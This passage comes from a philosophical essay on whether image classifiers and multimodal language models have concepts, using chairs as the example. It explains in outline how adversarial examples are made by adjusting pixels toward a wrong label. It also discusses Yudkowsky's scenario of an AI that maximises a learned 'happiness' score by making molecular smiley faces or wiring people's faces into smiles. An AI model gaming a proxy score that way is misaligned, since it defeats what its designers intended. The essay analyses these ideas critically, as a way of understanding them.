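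That figure exaggerates the difference between the network and people. Many of the random positions were far from the camera, where people would miss some objects too, and most of the objects the network identified correctly were nearby. But distance does not explain every error. Rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to make the network misidentify it, and people could still recognise many of the objects it got wrong. The network was far more accurate with balls, which look much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions that the network mislabelled.

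"Strike (with) a Pose" reported that over 99% of the positions that misled Inception-v3 also misled two other ImageNet networks. But if those networks also fail in about 97% of all positions, chance alone would make them fail in about 97% of the positions that misled Inception-v3.

Retraining the network with added pictures of the 30 objects in misleading positions did not make it much better at recognising other objects of the same kinds. It seems to have learned only how those 30 objects looked, whereas someone who knows that a bus is a solid object can work out what any bus looks like on its side.

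### Learning from labels that look wrong

Networks make their oddest mistakes on adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. One way to make such a picture is to use the same calculation as in training, but adjust the pixels instead of the weights to raise the score for the wrong label.

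A simple sum shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is the sum of 150,528 inputs, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight of the same size. If every input changes slightly in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the total change is typically about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the effect of changing one input. If every input instead changes in the direction that raises the score, nothing cancels, and the total change is 150,528 times that effect. So a carefully chosen change can affect the score about 388 times as much as random noise of the same size. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains that a deep network, though not a simple sum, behaves enough like one for small differences to accumulate through its layers.

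An adversarial example made for one network often misleads others too, even into giving the same wrong label. An accident of one network's weights would not explain this, because other networks should not share that accident.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these networks had all learned the same real but fragile features. For them, a feature is any number that can be calculated from a picture. Let f(x) be the number for picture x, and let the label y be +1 for a chair and −1 for anything else. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that it tends to be higher for chairs than for other things. It is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

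useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the average for a feature that detects seats is 0.8, and an invisible change to the image can lower it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust, since its average is still 0.7 at worst. Now suppose the average for a faint pattern in the pixels is 0.3, and an invisible change can lower it by 0.5. The pattern helps with ordinary photographs, but its average can fall to −0.2, at which point the pattern indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training uses both features because both reduce the error.

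To test whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They then chose a random new label for each training photograph and altered the photograph invisibly until the network gave that label, so a photograph of a dog might now be classified as "cat". They paired each altered photograph with its new label. To a person, the collection looked like ordinary photographs with random labels. Finally, they trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

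The second network's verdicts were right 63.3% of the time. If the invisible changes had only exploited accidents of the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real cats, and about one in ten of its verdicts would have been right.

Some visible evidence for the new labels may have leaked into the altered photographs, and Gabriel Goh did find a small leak. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the new label depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would call real dogs cats. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions with a reduced form of ImageNet.

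| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the invisible changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and that people do not notice.

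Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already hard to mislead. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures also became much harder to mislead. So the weakness depends on what is in the pictures as well as on how the network learns from them.

This result changes the argument from errors. The second network classified most ordinary photographs correctly, agreeing with people about which ones showed cats, but it relied on features that nobody could see. The same fragile features contribute to a normal network's correct verdicts, and its mistakes about adversarial examples reveal them.

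These features may be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features that people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that an invisible change can disturb the part without disturbing the whole feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues thought. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

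Some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features, the patterns that help a network classify images but are easily disrupted by small changes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made examples of this kind, and that a network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as flaws specific to one set of weights.

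### Artefacts or discoveries

Patterns that reliably predict "chair" in photographs may not be properties of chairs. Buckner compares them to lens flare, the streaks and discs that appear in a photograph taken towards the sun. Lens flare isn't random, and a viewer can use it to work out where the light is coming from. But the lens partly determines what it looks like, and nobody would find it by inspecting the scene. Buckner calls this kind of pattern an artefact, and he objects that people debating adversarial examples usually consider only whether a feature is noise or a genuine signal.

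A furniture catalogue could easily contain an artefact. If one studio photographs all the chairs, another photographs all the lamps, and the first studio's camera leaves a faint pattern in every picture it takes, that pattern predicts "chair" perfectly in the catalogue. A network may learn the pattern, and a second network may learn it from the first one's adversarial examples, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

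Buckner warns against concluding that a feature is an artefact merely because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real, and someone who ignored them might not understand why one mating display succeeds and another fails. In its first protein-folding competition, the network AlphaFold beat existing methods on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner suggests that it may have done so by using complex patterns that are spread along the whole protein and that people find hard to grasp.

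Quine argued that evolution equipped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors make predictions. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to think that other features are worse.

To tell discoveries from artefacts, Buckner recommends finding out how each kind of feature arises, checking whether very different methods detect the same one, and seeing what happens when someone intervenes. In the catalogue, photographing a chair with the other studio's camera would be enough to show that the pattern is an artefact, because it would vanish although the chair had not changed.

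A network seems less likely to make discoveries about chairs than about proteins. People make chairs for other people to sit on, and they decide what to call a chair using features they can perceive. A pattern that nobody can see might be excellent evidence that an object is a chair, but it could hardly be what makes the object a chair.

### Looking like a chair and being fit to sit on

A program could also identify chairs by what they are for. Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, built a detector that works on a three-dimensional model of a scene. It places a simulated human figure in a sitting pose at different points and tests whether the scene would support it there. They report that the detector needs very few training examples, and that after training on a few chairs it also finds benches and sofas.

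The detector is right to find the sofas if the question is where one could sit, and a classifier that has only learned what chairs look like may miss them. If the question is which things are chairs, including the sofas is a mistake, though an understandable one, because sofas and chairs serve the same purpose. As a test for chairs, the detector includes too much, like the definitions by purpose that Minsky considered.

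A detector that relies only on where a body could sit should be unaffected by repainting a chair to look like elephant skin. But it should have trouble with the chair that is upside down on the café table, since nobody could sit on it. People still call it a chair because they can see how it would work the right way up. So sorting chairs as people do requires using both appearance and purpose, and knowing how they are connected. Grabner and colleagues presented function as a cue to use alongside appearance.

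### A second look

People sometimes make the same mistakes as networks. Buckner describes a study by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who altered pictures in ways that could mislead people who saw them only briefly. One was a photograph of a cat that people often took for a dog. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that look like nonsense but that networks label with high confidence. When people had to choose which label a computer would give, they did better than chance on most of the pictures.

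Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture how things look to people but lack the resources to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can agree that a pattern of stripes looks a bit like a school bus without believing that it is one. People's ability to guess a machine's label is therefore weaker evidence that the two are similar than people making the machine's mistake themselves, as they did in the study by Elsayed and colleagues.

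If people and networks make similar mistakes at a glance, the important difference may be what happens afterwards. A person who mistakes a cat for a dog can look longer and change their mind. An ordinary classifier computes its scores once and will compute the same scores if given the same picture again. Training does not teach it to check its first answer, because only correct answers are rewarded.

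Another reply is that most of these pictures aren't natural inputs, so on Valiant's view the verdicts on them don't matter. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that testing a network far from its training data reveals little about what it does on inputs it handles competently. They compare this to asking a five-year-old who has never been to school about algebraic topology.

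This is a good reply to some of the evidence, since there are no cats with elephant skin and Mordvintsev and colleagues made their dumbbell pictures from noise. It is weaker for the odd poses, because buses sometimes overturn and people sometimes turn chairs upside down. Huskies, too, are often in snow, even if a particular set of 20 photographs has no examples of this.

The reply that a network's verdicts on unnatural pictures don't matter fails against the main result of Ilyas and colleagues. They used unnatural pictures to find out which features a network can use, but they tested their networks on ordinary photographs, and the features worked there too. A defender of the network can still say that only its verdicts on natural pictures matter, not how it reaches them, but then the defender is claiming only that the network sorts those pictures as people do.

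### Searching for the highest score

Which inputs are natural also depends on how people use the classifier. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that the more intelligent machines might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

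His reasoning starts from the training examples, which might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. The examples therefore fit a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles just as well as a rule that excludes them. If the machine only sorted photographs, it would never come across one, so it wouldn't matter which rule it had learned. But a machine that acts to get the highest possible score will make whatever scores highest, even if nothing like it has ever existed.

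A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about every design it is used to select. Suppose a program generates a million designs for chairs and keeps the ten that the classifier scores highest. The classifier is right about every design except ten tangles of metal, which it scores above all the real chairs. Its error rate is only 0.001%, but the program keeps the ten tangles and no chairs.

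Adversarial examples come from searching for inputs that a classifier scores highly on the wrong label. When Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to turn noise into a banana by raising the banana score alone, it did not work very well. They got recognisable bananas only after they also required the picture to have the statistics of a natural photograph, for instance by making neighbouring pixels similar. Apparently a picture could score highly as a banana without looking much like one. Freiesleben and König accept that unnatural inputs help in checking robustness, and anyone who plans to optimise against a classifier needs such a check.

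Hibbard replied that a machine this powerful would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to tell a molecule from a face, and that the hard part is knowing which differences matter. He is right that the examples don't settle which ones matter. But every learner favours some rules over others, as he also says, so it may still favour the right one. A present-day language model can usually explain why a molecular smiley face is not what Hibbard had in mind. This makes the example less worrying than it was in 2008, but the model is judging a case that someone thought to ask about, and a search can find cases that nobody has thought of.

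Hibbard wanted people to be happy, so even perfect recognition of smiles would not have been enough. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Similarly, a program that designs chairs to score well in photographs could produce a painted cardboard chair that looks right but collapses when someone sits on it. Its builders could add a simulated sitter like the one Grabner and colleagues used, but the cardboard chair would still pass if the simulation checked only the chair's shape and not its strength.

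## What having a concept takes beyond recognition

A person who learns that a chair is painted cardboard will probably decide not to sit on it. To decide this, they have to know that people sit on chairs, that people are heavy and that cardboard bends. Many philosophers think a thinker needs at least some knowledge of this kind to have the concept of a chair at all. This gives them an argument against classifiers that doesn't depend on any mistakes:

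1. Having a concept takes more than sorting things correctly.
2. A pure classifier only sorts.
3. So a pure classifier has no concepts.

If the premises are true, even a classifier that never made an error would lack the concept of a chair. The second premise is true almost by definition, since a pure classifier is a program that only outputs a label. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, and the philosophers who accept it disagree about what having a concept requires beyond recognition.

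### A parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that having the concept of green takes more than reliably saying "green" in front of green things. The speaker must also know, for example, which conditions are good for telling colours by looking. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's view, used the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as any person, but a person also knows that red things are coloured, that they aren't green, and that anything scarlet is red. The parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk and has no reasons for it. Brandom thought that a response applies a concept only if whoever makes the response can use it in inferences. Otherwise, he pointed out, a piece of iron would have a concept of dampness, because it reliably rusts in damp air.

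A chair classifier is in the parrot's position. If it has many labels, it picks the one with the highest score and excludes all the others in the same way, so it may seem to make one inference, that a chair is not a lamp. But if its builders add "furniture" to the list, the program will also exclude "furniture" whenever it picks "chair", although every chair is a piece of furniture.

It is hard to say which inferences a thinker must be able to make to have the concept of a chair. A four-year-old knows that she can climb onto a chair but may not know that it is furniture. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about anything to do with chairs have different concepts of a chair. If only some count, we need a list of the required ones, and such a list looks very much like a definition. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection for decades. It is a serious problem for Brandom's account,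 but the classifier fails the test whichever inferences are required, because it makes none from its label.

### Combining and comparing

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the chair is broken and that the lamp is heavy must also be able to think that the chair is heavy and that the lamp is broken. Evans's idea was that a thought draws on separate abilities, such as the ability to think of the chair and the ability to think of something as broken, and that each can be used in other combinations.

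The label "chair" has no parts to recombine. Suppose someone trains a network with the labels "red chair", "blue chair", "red lamp" and "blue lamp", but has no photographs of blue lamps. The four labels are unrelated in the network's output, so training only makes it less likely to choose "blue lamp". If the network has separate outputs for colour and kind of object, it may label the first blue lamp it is shown correctly. Even then, nothing in its output stands for the particular lamp, so it can't represent that this lamp is the one that was in the hall yesterday.

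Many animals might fail Evans's test too. Florian Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, prefers accounts of concepts that animals can satisfy, because a sufficiently demanding notion would exclude neural networks by fiat. He takes one from Elisabeth Camp, who imagines a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat. The first dog seems to represent two individuals and two roles, and to combine them in different ways. Boge also adopts Camp's condition that a thinker can use a concept when the thing it applies to is absent. Many animals can do this, since they represent what is at a distant place and reach it by a route they have never taken.

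The chair classifier fails this condition. It produces a label only when someone gives it a picture, and it can't consider whether there might be a chair in the next room.

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels based their account of what it takes to have a concept on Irene Pepperberg's studies of a parrot called Alex. Alex could answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different, and in what respect, such as colour or shape. He also succeeded with unfamiliar objects and with colours that were new to the test. Newen and Bartels concluded that to have any concept, a thinker needs at least a small net of them. To have the concept of red, for example, it needs the concept of another colour and two concepts that contrast in some other way, such as round and square. A red object can be round or square, but not both.

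A classifier that only distinguishes chairs from everything else has no such net. Separate outputs for colour and kind don't seem to be enough for one either, because two unrelated classifiers in one box could produce the same outputs, and it is hard to see how sharing a box would give either of them a concept. The box also couldn't work out the respect in which two objects matched, as Alex did. Newen and Bartels attribute a net of concepts only if this is the most fruitful way to explain a creature's behaviour, and two separate classifiers explain everything the box does.

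### Pet fish and toy chairs

Fodor went further and argued, in 1998, that recognising examples is no part of having a concept. His best-known example is pet fish. Anyone who has the concepts of a pet and a fish can combine them into the concept of a pet fish. If having a concept included being able to recognise good examples of it, then someone who could recognise good examples of pets, such as dogs, and of fish, such as trout, should also be able to recognise good examples of pet fish. But the best example of a pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is not a typical pet or a typical fish. Fodor concluded that these recognition abilities aren't part of the concepts, because they don't combine in the way the concepts do.

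Classifier scores have the same problem. Suppose one classifier learned "toy" from teddy bears and building blocks, and another learned "chair" from photographs of furnished rooms. A plastic chair from a doll's house might score 0.2 as a toy and 0.3 as a chair, while a teddy bear sitting in an armchair might score 0.9 on both. A program that looked for toy chairs by multiplying the scores would give the plastic chair 0.06 and the teddy bear 0.81, so it would rank the teddy bear as the better example.

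One can resist Fodor's conclusion by saying that only simple concepts require the ability to recognise examples, and that having the concept of a pet fish just takes having the two simpler concepts and combining them. Fodor held that whatever is essential to having the simpler concepts must also be essential to having the combined one, but it isn't obvious why. His argument works better against the claim that having a concept is just being able to recognise examples than against the claim that it takes this ability among other things.

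Some classifiers accept whole phrases as labels, so they can be tested on how well they combine concepts. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on Buckner's later book about deep learning, reports tests of CLIP by Lewis, Nayak and others. CLIP was right over 92% of the time with phrases such as "red cube". With phrases such as "red cube and blue sphere", which require matching each colour to the right object, it was right on 31.4% of new combinations. With phrases such as "cube behind cylinder", it was right on 26.8% of the training examples and none of the new combinations. Random guessing would have got some of those new combinations right, so CLIP probably scored the wrong captions systematically higher.

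These results from 2023 show that a network can combine a colour with a shape and still be unable to represent which of two objects is behind the other, but they don't show what the systems of 2026 can do.

### A stand-in for a concept

Something inside a good chair classifier seems to do part of the job that the concept of a chair does for a person, even if the classifier fails all these tests. Boge calls it a functional concept proxy. A proxy does the work of something else in some settings only, like a colleague who votes on your behalf at one meeting but doesn't take over the rest of your job. His definition is relative to a set of tasks, T. A part of a network is a functional concept proxy if it meets two conditions:

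- in every task in T, it plays all the causal roles that a concept would play;
- in some task outside T, it does not.

By a concept, Boge means a relatively stable but revisable mental representation that explains certain cognitive abilities and successes.

Minsky's recogniser seems to fit the definition in the warehouse of chairs and floor lamps. Its rule does the same job there as the staff's concept of a chair, until a table arrives. Boge accepts such consequences, and says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person" because its makers built one in. He is more interested in deep networks because they develop proxies that nobody built in, perhaps including some for features that people have no concept of.

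Boge gives several reasons for not saying outright that networks have concepts. One is that some philosophers think mental representation depends on consciousness, and there is little evidence that present networks are conscious. He relies more on the fact that people can enrich a concept by connecting it to others. In an example he borrows from Gadi Singer of Intel, biology students start a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and their concept becomes much richer as they learn about prions and the effects of diabetes on cells. Boge thinks that training a network to minimise one fixed measure of error is probably not enough to let it enrich concepts in this way. He doesn't think the network's limited number of connections is the main obstacle, because brains are finite too.

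Boge also points to an experiment by Bau and colleagues (2018) on a network that generates pictures. Switching off certain units removed trees from the pictures. Other units produced flaws such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. A person who learns what belongs in a bedroom would not connect beds with violet smudges. Boge argues that if the smudges are as meaningful to the network as the beds, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and that it has probably learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

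This conclusion seems too strong. A person with floaters in their eyes sees specks drifting over every bed but still has the concept of a bed. Admittedly, the person knows the specks are not part of the room, and nothing suggests the network could make this distinction. But the pictures got better when the researchers switched off the smudge units, so the rest of what the network had learned did not depend on them.

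Boge's definition also covers a wide range of systems, because a single failure outside T makes something a proxy, however large T is. The term therefore applies both to the automatic door and to a network that can do nearly everything a person can do with a concept, and it doesn't indicate how close either comes to having one.

### Unfolding the crumpled paper

Buckner is more willing than Boge to say that networks form something like general ideas. He starts from a problem that John Locke raised in 1690. People see only particular triangles, yet they have a general idea of a triangle, which Locke said must be "all and none of these at once", covering both equilateral and scalene triangles without being either. George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume thought that people reason about triangles in general by using a particular triangle as a stand-in and attending only to the relevant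 features. But this doesn't explain how the mind finds suitable stand-ins, and Hume called the faculty that does so magical.

A chair seen from the front looks more like some other objects seen from the front than like itself seen from behind. Computer vision researchers call position, size and angle nuisance variables, because they greatly change the pixels without changing whether something is a chair. These variables are one reason chairs were the hardest of the twenty categories in the 2012 Pascal contest, where the networks Buckner discusses labelled them with 50 to 70% accuracy.

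Buckner explains how networks tell chairs from tables by treating each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures are close together. At first the chair pictures and the table pictures are mixed up, like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The network has to unfold the sheets to separate them. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction, and it alternates between two steps.

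In the first step, called convolution, the network passes a small filter over the picture. The filter, which might respond to vertical edges, produces a number for each position. In the second step, called pooling, the network passes on only the largest number from several neighbouring positions. Suppose the edge of a chair leg produces the numbers 0, 7, 1, 0 in four neighbouring positions. If the leg is slightly further to the right, the numbers might be 0, 0, 7, 1. Pooling passes on 7 in both cases, so the next layer receives the same number.

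Pooling over filters for edges at different angles makes the network tolerant of tilt in the same way. The next layer's filters combine edges into corners, and pooling makes the network tolerant of small changes in where the corners are. After many such rounds, the network represents pictures of chairs from different angles as similar to one another and very different from pictures of tables. Buckner therefore counts one way of representing pictures as more abstract than another, for a given range of sorting tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks.

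Buckner stresses that none of this requires an explicit definition of a chair. The account also makes sense of what Locke said about the general idea of a triangle. It treats that idea as a region of the transformed space that contains points for equilateral and scalene triangles but is not itself a triangle.

If a network could run these transformations in reverse, it could start from the category and produce examples, something Hume could not explain. Buckner reports that networks can generate pictures of chairs from many angles, and new chairs intermediate between two existing designs. But pooling discards information, so a classifier can't simply run backwards, and the network that drew the chairs was built to generate images.

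A network that draws chairs comes closer to meeting Camp's condition than a classifier does, because it can produce an image of a chair when none is in view. But it draws one only when someone asks, and it doesn't use the drawing to find a chair or to decide anything. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* makes a related objection to Buckner's later book, that going from the idea of a bell to a picture of one is a different ability from going from that idea to the idea of food. A network that can draw a chair may still be unable to get from "chair" to "somewhere to sit".

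Buckner sets aside Frege's demand for objective standards of correctness, so his account explains how one system might come to group pictures but leaves open whether it groups them correctly.

### Similar in what respect?

Edmund Husserl objected in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) that empiricist accounts of abstraction are circular. According to these accounts, people form the concept of a chair by noticing what chairs have in common and ignoring their differences. But any two things have something in common. A white chair resembles a white refrigerator in colour and a stool in height. To group it with other chairs, people have to attend to the respect in which chairs are alike, which seems to require already having the concept of a chair. The same problem arises if people learn which respects matter from earlier similarities, because those must also be similarities in some respect.

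A classifier avoids the circle because it doesn't have to choose the respect in which chairs are alike. The labels determine which pictures belong together, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the network groups them that way. This explanation involves only pixels, labels and arithmetic, so it doesn't presuppose that the network already has the concept. But the people who supplied the labels did have it. Training therefore explains how a network can learn a grouping from people, but not how anyone came to group chairs together.

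As Quine pointed out, similarity also can't provide the ideas of one chair, another chair and the same chair again. Similarity may be enough for telling water from other things, but thinking about chairs involves these ideas too. Quine thought people learn them along with plurals and words such as "same" and "another". A classifier may give the label "chair" to a picture of one chair and to a picture of six. Some networks draw a box around each object they find, so they can count the chairs in a picture, but the boxes don't show whether a chair in the next picture is one of the same chairs.

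### Chairs, pictures or pixels

When a classifier labels a photograph "chair", the label could be about the chair that was in front of the camera, about the photograph, or about a pattern in the pixels. Which of these it is about affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone makes a convincing picture of a chair entirely on a computer. The label "chair" is correct if it is about pictures but wrong if it is about chairs, because there was no chair. If the label is about whatever pattern the network responds to, the network can never be wrong.

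Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss the third possibility using an imaginary program that makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They argue that its training shows only that the program responds to some property S, which most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. S may be too complicated for any human to grasp. Two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to very different properties that happen to coincide in the cases tested so far. If the program is really detecting S, an adversarial example doesn't make it misclassify anything, and shows only that S and being a stop sign don't always occur together.

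Cappelen and Dever consider the proposal that we treat the blinking light as evidence of a stop sign without asking what it means. They reply that the light is good evidence only if S and stop signs will continue to go together, and that training gives no reason to expect this. Their reply underestimates the value of testing, because success on many new photographs is a good statistical reason to expect success on more from the same source. It is not a good reason to expect success on photographs from elsewhere, as the story of the tanks illustrates.

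Cappelen and Dever's own answer is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or a mental state means depends partly on things outside the person who has it. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this view, admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell the difference. Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of a program's output likewise can't be found by looking at its internal computations. They imagine a bank whose network gives its customers credit scores. With different training data, the same network might have predicted people's favourite films.

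On this kind of view, the network's label "chair" is about chairs because the people who labelled the training photographs used the word for chairs, and training tied the network's output to their use. The network is therefore wrong if it labels a tangle of metal "chair", whatever properties the tangle has.

This rules out the third possibility, but the training history doesn't settle whether the label is about chairs or photographs of chairs, because every chair in the training set reached the network as a photograph. The network's use might settle it. If a shop uses the network to organise a catalogue, "chair" is the right label for a convincing computer-made picture of a chair, but if a robot uses it to fetch chairs, that label is a mistake. It would be odd but not absurd, then, for the same network's label to be about pictures in the shop and about chairs in the robot.

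Under externalism, a system's label can also be about something the system has no concept of. The squawk of Brandom's parrot may be about red things because of its trainer, even if the parrot has no concept of red. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a program might sometimes count as part of its user's mind, in which case the user and the program would have the concept together.

Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, study the difference between images and objects mathematically. They associate each object with all the data that sensors could ever collect from it. For a chair, this includes every photograph anyone could take of it, from any distance or angle and in any light. A learner understands the object if, after a finite number of observations, it settles permanently on a program that is right about all of this data. They treat the number of possible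 pictures as infinite because, although finite, it is extremely large: a greyscale picture 256 pixels on a side can take about 10^157,826 forms.

Achille and Soatto's first result is that an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes its input through each layer once, can't represent the concept of an even number. Its output can switch between "even" and "odd" only finitely many times as the input number increases, so beyond some point it must give every number the same label. A program with a loop can classify any whole number by counting down to zero and switching between the two labels at each step. The network's limitation matters less for chairs, because pixel values have an upper limit. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate the correct answers within a limited range.

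Achille and Soatto's results about cameras are more relevant. A learner that only receives photographs can't be sure of identifying the object behind them, however many it gets. The object may be hidden or too far away to see, and a different object or a program that makes fake images could have produced the same photographs. A learner that controls the camera can do better, because it can move closer or go around an obstacle. Achille and Soatto argue that if two objects can be told apart at all, such a learner can, in a finite time, get a picture that distinguishes them. But nobody else can know for certain when it has succeeded, so they recommend continued testing.

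From the right spot, a flat painting of a chair may look exactly like a chair. An ordinary classifier has to accept whatever view it receives, while someone who can walk to the side will soon see that the painting is flat. But these results are about telling particular objects apart, not about which of them are chairs. A robot that had walked around every object in a house might have an exact record of what each one looked like and still be unable to pick out the ones people call chairs.

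### Labelling and talking

Many of the systems that people now use to identify objects in photographs are language models that also accept pictures, rather than pure classifiers. Given a photograph of a chair, such a model can name the chair and say that a person could sit on it, or that a cardboard one would probably collapse. It can also discuss a chair that nobody has photographed, compare two chairs by colour or shape, and give a goldfish as an example of a pet fish.

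These models do much more than sort, so the second premise of the argument is false of them. But that doesn't show that they have concepts. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would seem to draw inferences without making any, so whether a system has concepts also depends on how it produces its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the comparison with Block's machine is hard to maintain given what researchers have found inside language models. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model connects different descriptions and pictures of the same thing through a single internal feature. At the second, it connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball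 player, and keeps track of changes in the world. At the third, it stops relying on many memorised facts and uses a principle that unites them.

Their main example at the first level is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The feature is active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentions it, in any of several languages. Only that bridge activates it most strongly, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

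This evidence matters because a system can label pictures and talk about things without connecting the two abilities. Suppose a phone app uses a classifier to produce the word "chair" and passes the word to a language model that never receives the photograph. The app can answer questions about chairs, but it is like Brandom's parrot paired with a person who draws conclusions from its squawks. A single feature that responds to both pictures and words suggests that Claude was not divided in this way, at least for the Golden Gate Bridge. Chairs are a general category rather than a particular object like the bridge, but Beckmann and Queloz also mention features for more general categories, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

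Forcing the feature to an extreme value showed that it affects what the model writes, but it also produced an absurd claim that nobody would make just from thinking hard about a bridge. Boge might take this as a sign that the feature is only a proxy, which stops working like a concept outside its usual tasks. But the feature never reaches such values in normal use, and a similarly extreme intervention in a person's brain might make them talk nonsense too. Boge expected the claim that networks have concepts to be easier to defend for systems with several kinds of input.

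Beckmann and Queloz also ask whether a model can apply a concept incorrectly, rather than merely respond differently from people. They describe two accounts on which it can. The first requires only that people can assess the model's use of the concept, which they do during and after training. The second requires an internal state to have the function of representing something, which it can acquire because training selects states for their effects. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that any good account of meaning in neural networks should explain how error is possible and distinguish real content from mere correlation. Beckmann and Queloz's two accounts partly supply the objective standards that Frege required, though the second depends on a disputed theory of functions.

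Finding a feature of this kind in a model doesn't show that the model uses it every time. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that the more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and simple rules of thumb. A model might use a general feature for chairs to answer one question and repeat a familiar phrase in answer to another, so we can't tell from a single correct answer which it relied on.

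## What it means for a network to implement a concept

Two machines could compute the same decision function for Minsky's chairs but work quite differently inside. One adds up the parts in sight, as Minsky's recogniser does. The other stores a table with 64 rows, one for each combination of parts, and reads the verdict from the matching row. Only the first machine contains a total that rises when another part comes into view, and raising that total by hand would make the verdict "chair" more likely.

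People who say that a network implements a concept usually mean that part of the network plays the role that the concept plays, not just that the network computes the right function. Two machines that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether they implement the concept of a chair. A network that labels photographs of rooms, for example, might recognise dining rooms partly by detecting chairs, although nobody gave it the label "chair". The labels it gives the photographs aren't enough to show whether it detects chairs.

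### The rock that recognises chairs

We can't learn whether a system implements a concept by looking inside it if we can interpret what we find however we like. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a simple kind if the mapping between the object's states and the program's states is loose enough.

Suppose someone holds four photographs in front of a rock, one each minute, showing a chair, a lamp, a chair and a lamp. The rock's atoms are always moving, so it is in a slightly different physical state each time. Call these states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we count r₁ and r₃ as "chair", and r₂ and r₄ as "not a chair", the rock has labelled all four photographs correctly.

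David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping must also hold in circumstances that didn't occur. If the third photograph had shown a lamp, the rock would still have been in r₃ or something very close to it, so the mapping would still have given the label "chair", whereas a real classifier would have given a different label.

Chalmers realised that this requirement wasn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for programs whose states have no internal structure. So he also required the program's state to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts to affect one another as the program specifies. Minsky's adder meets this stricter requirement for a program that counts chair parts, since it has a separate signal for each part and another for the total.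 The 64-row table doesn't, because nothing in it corresponds to the total.

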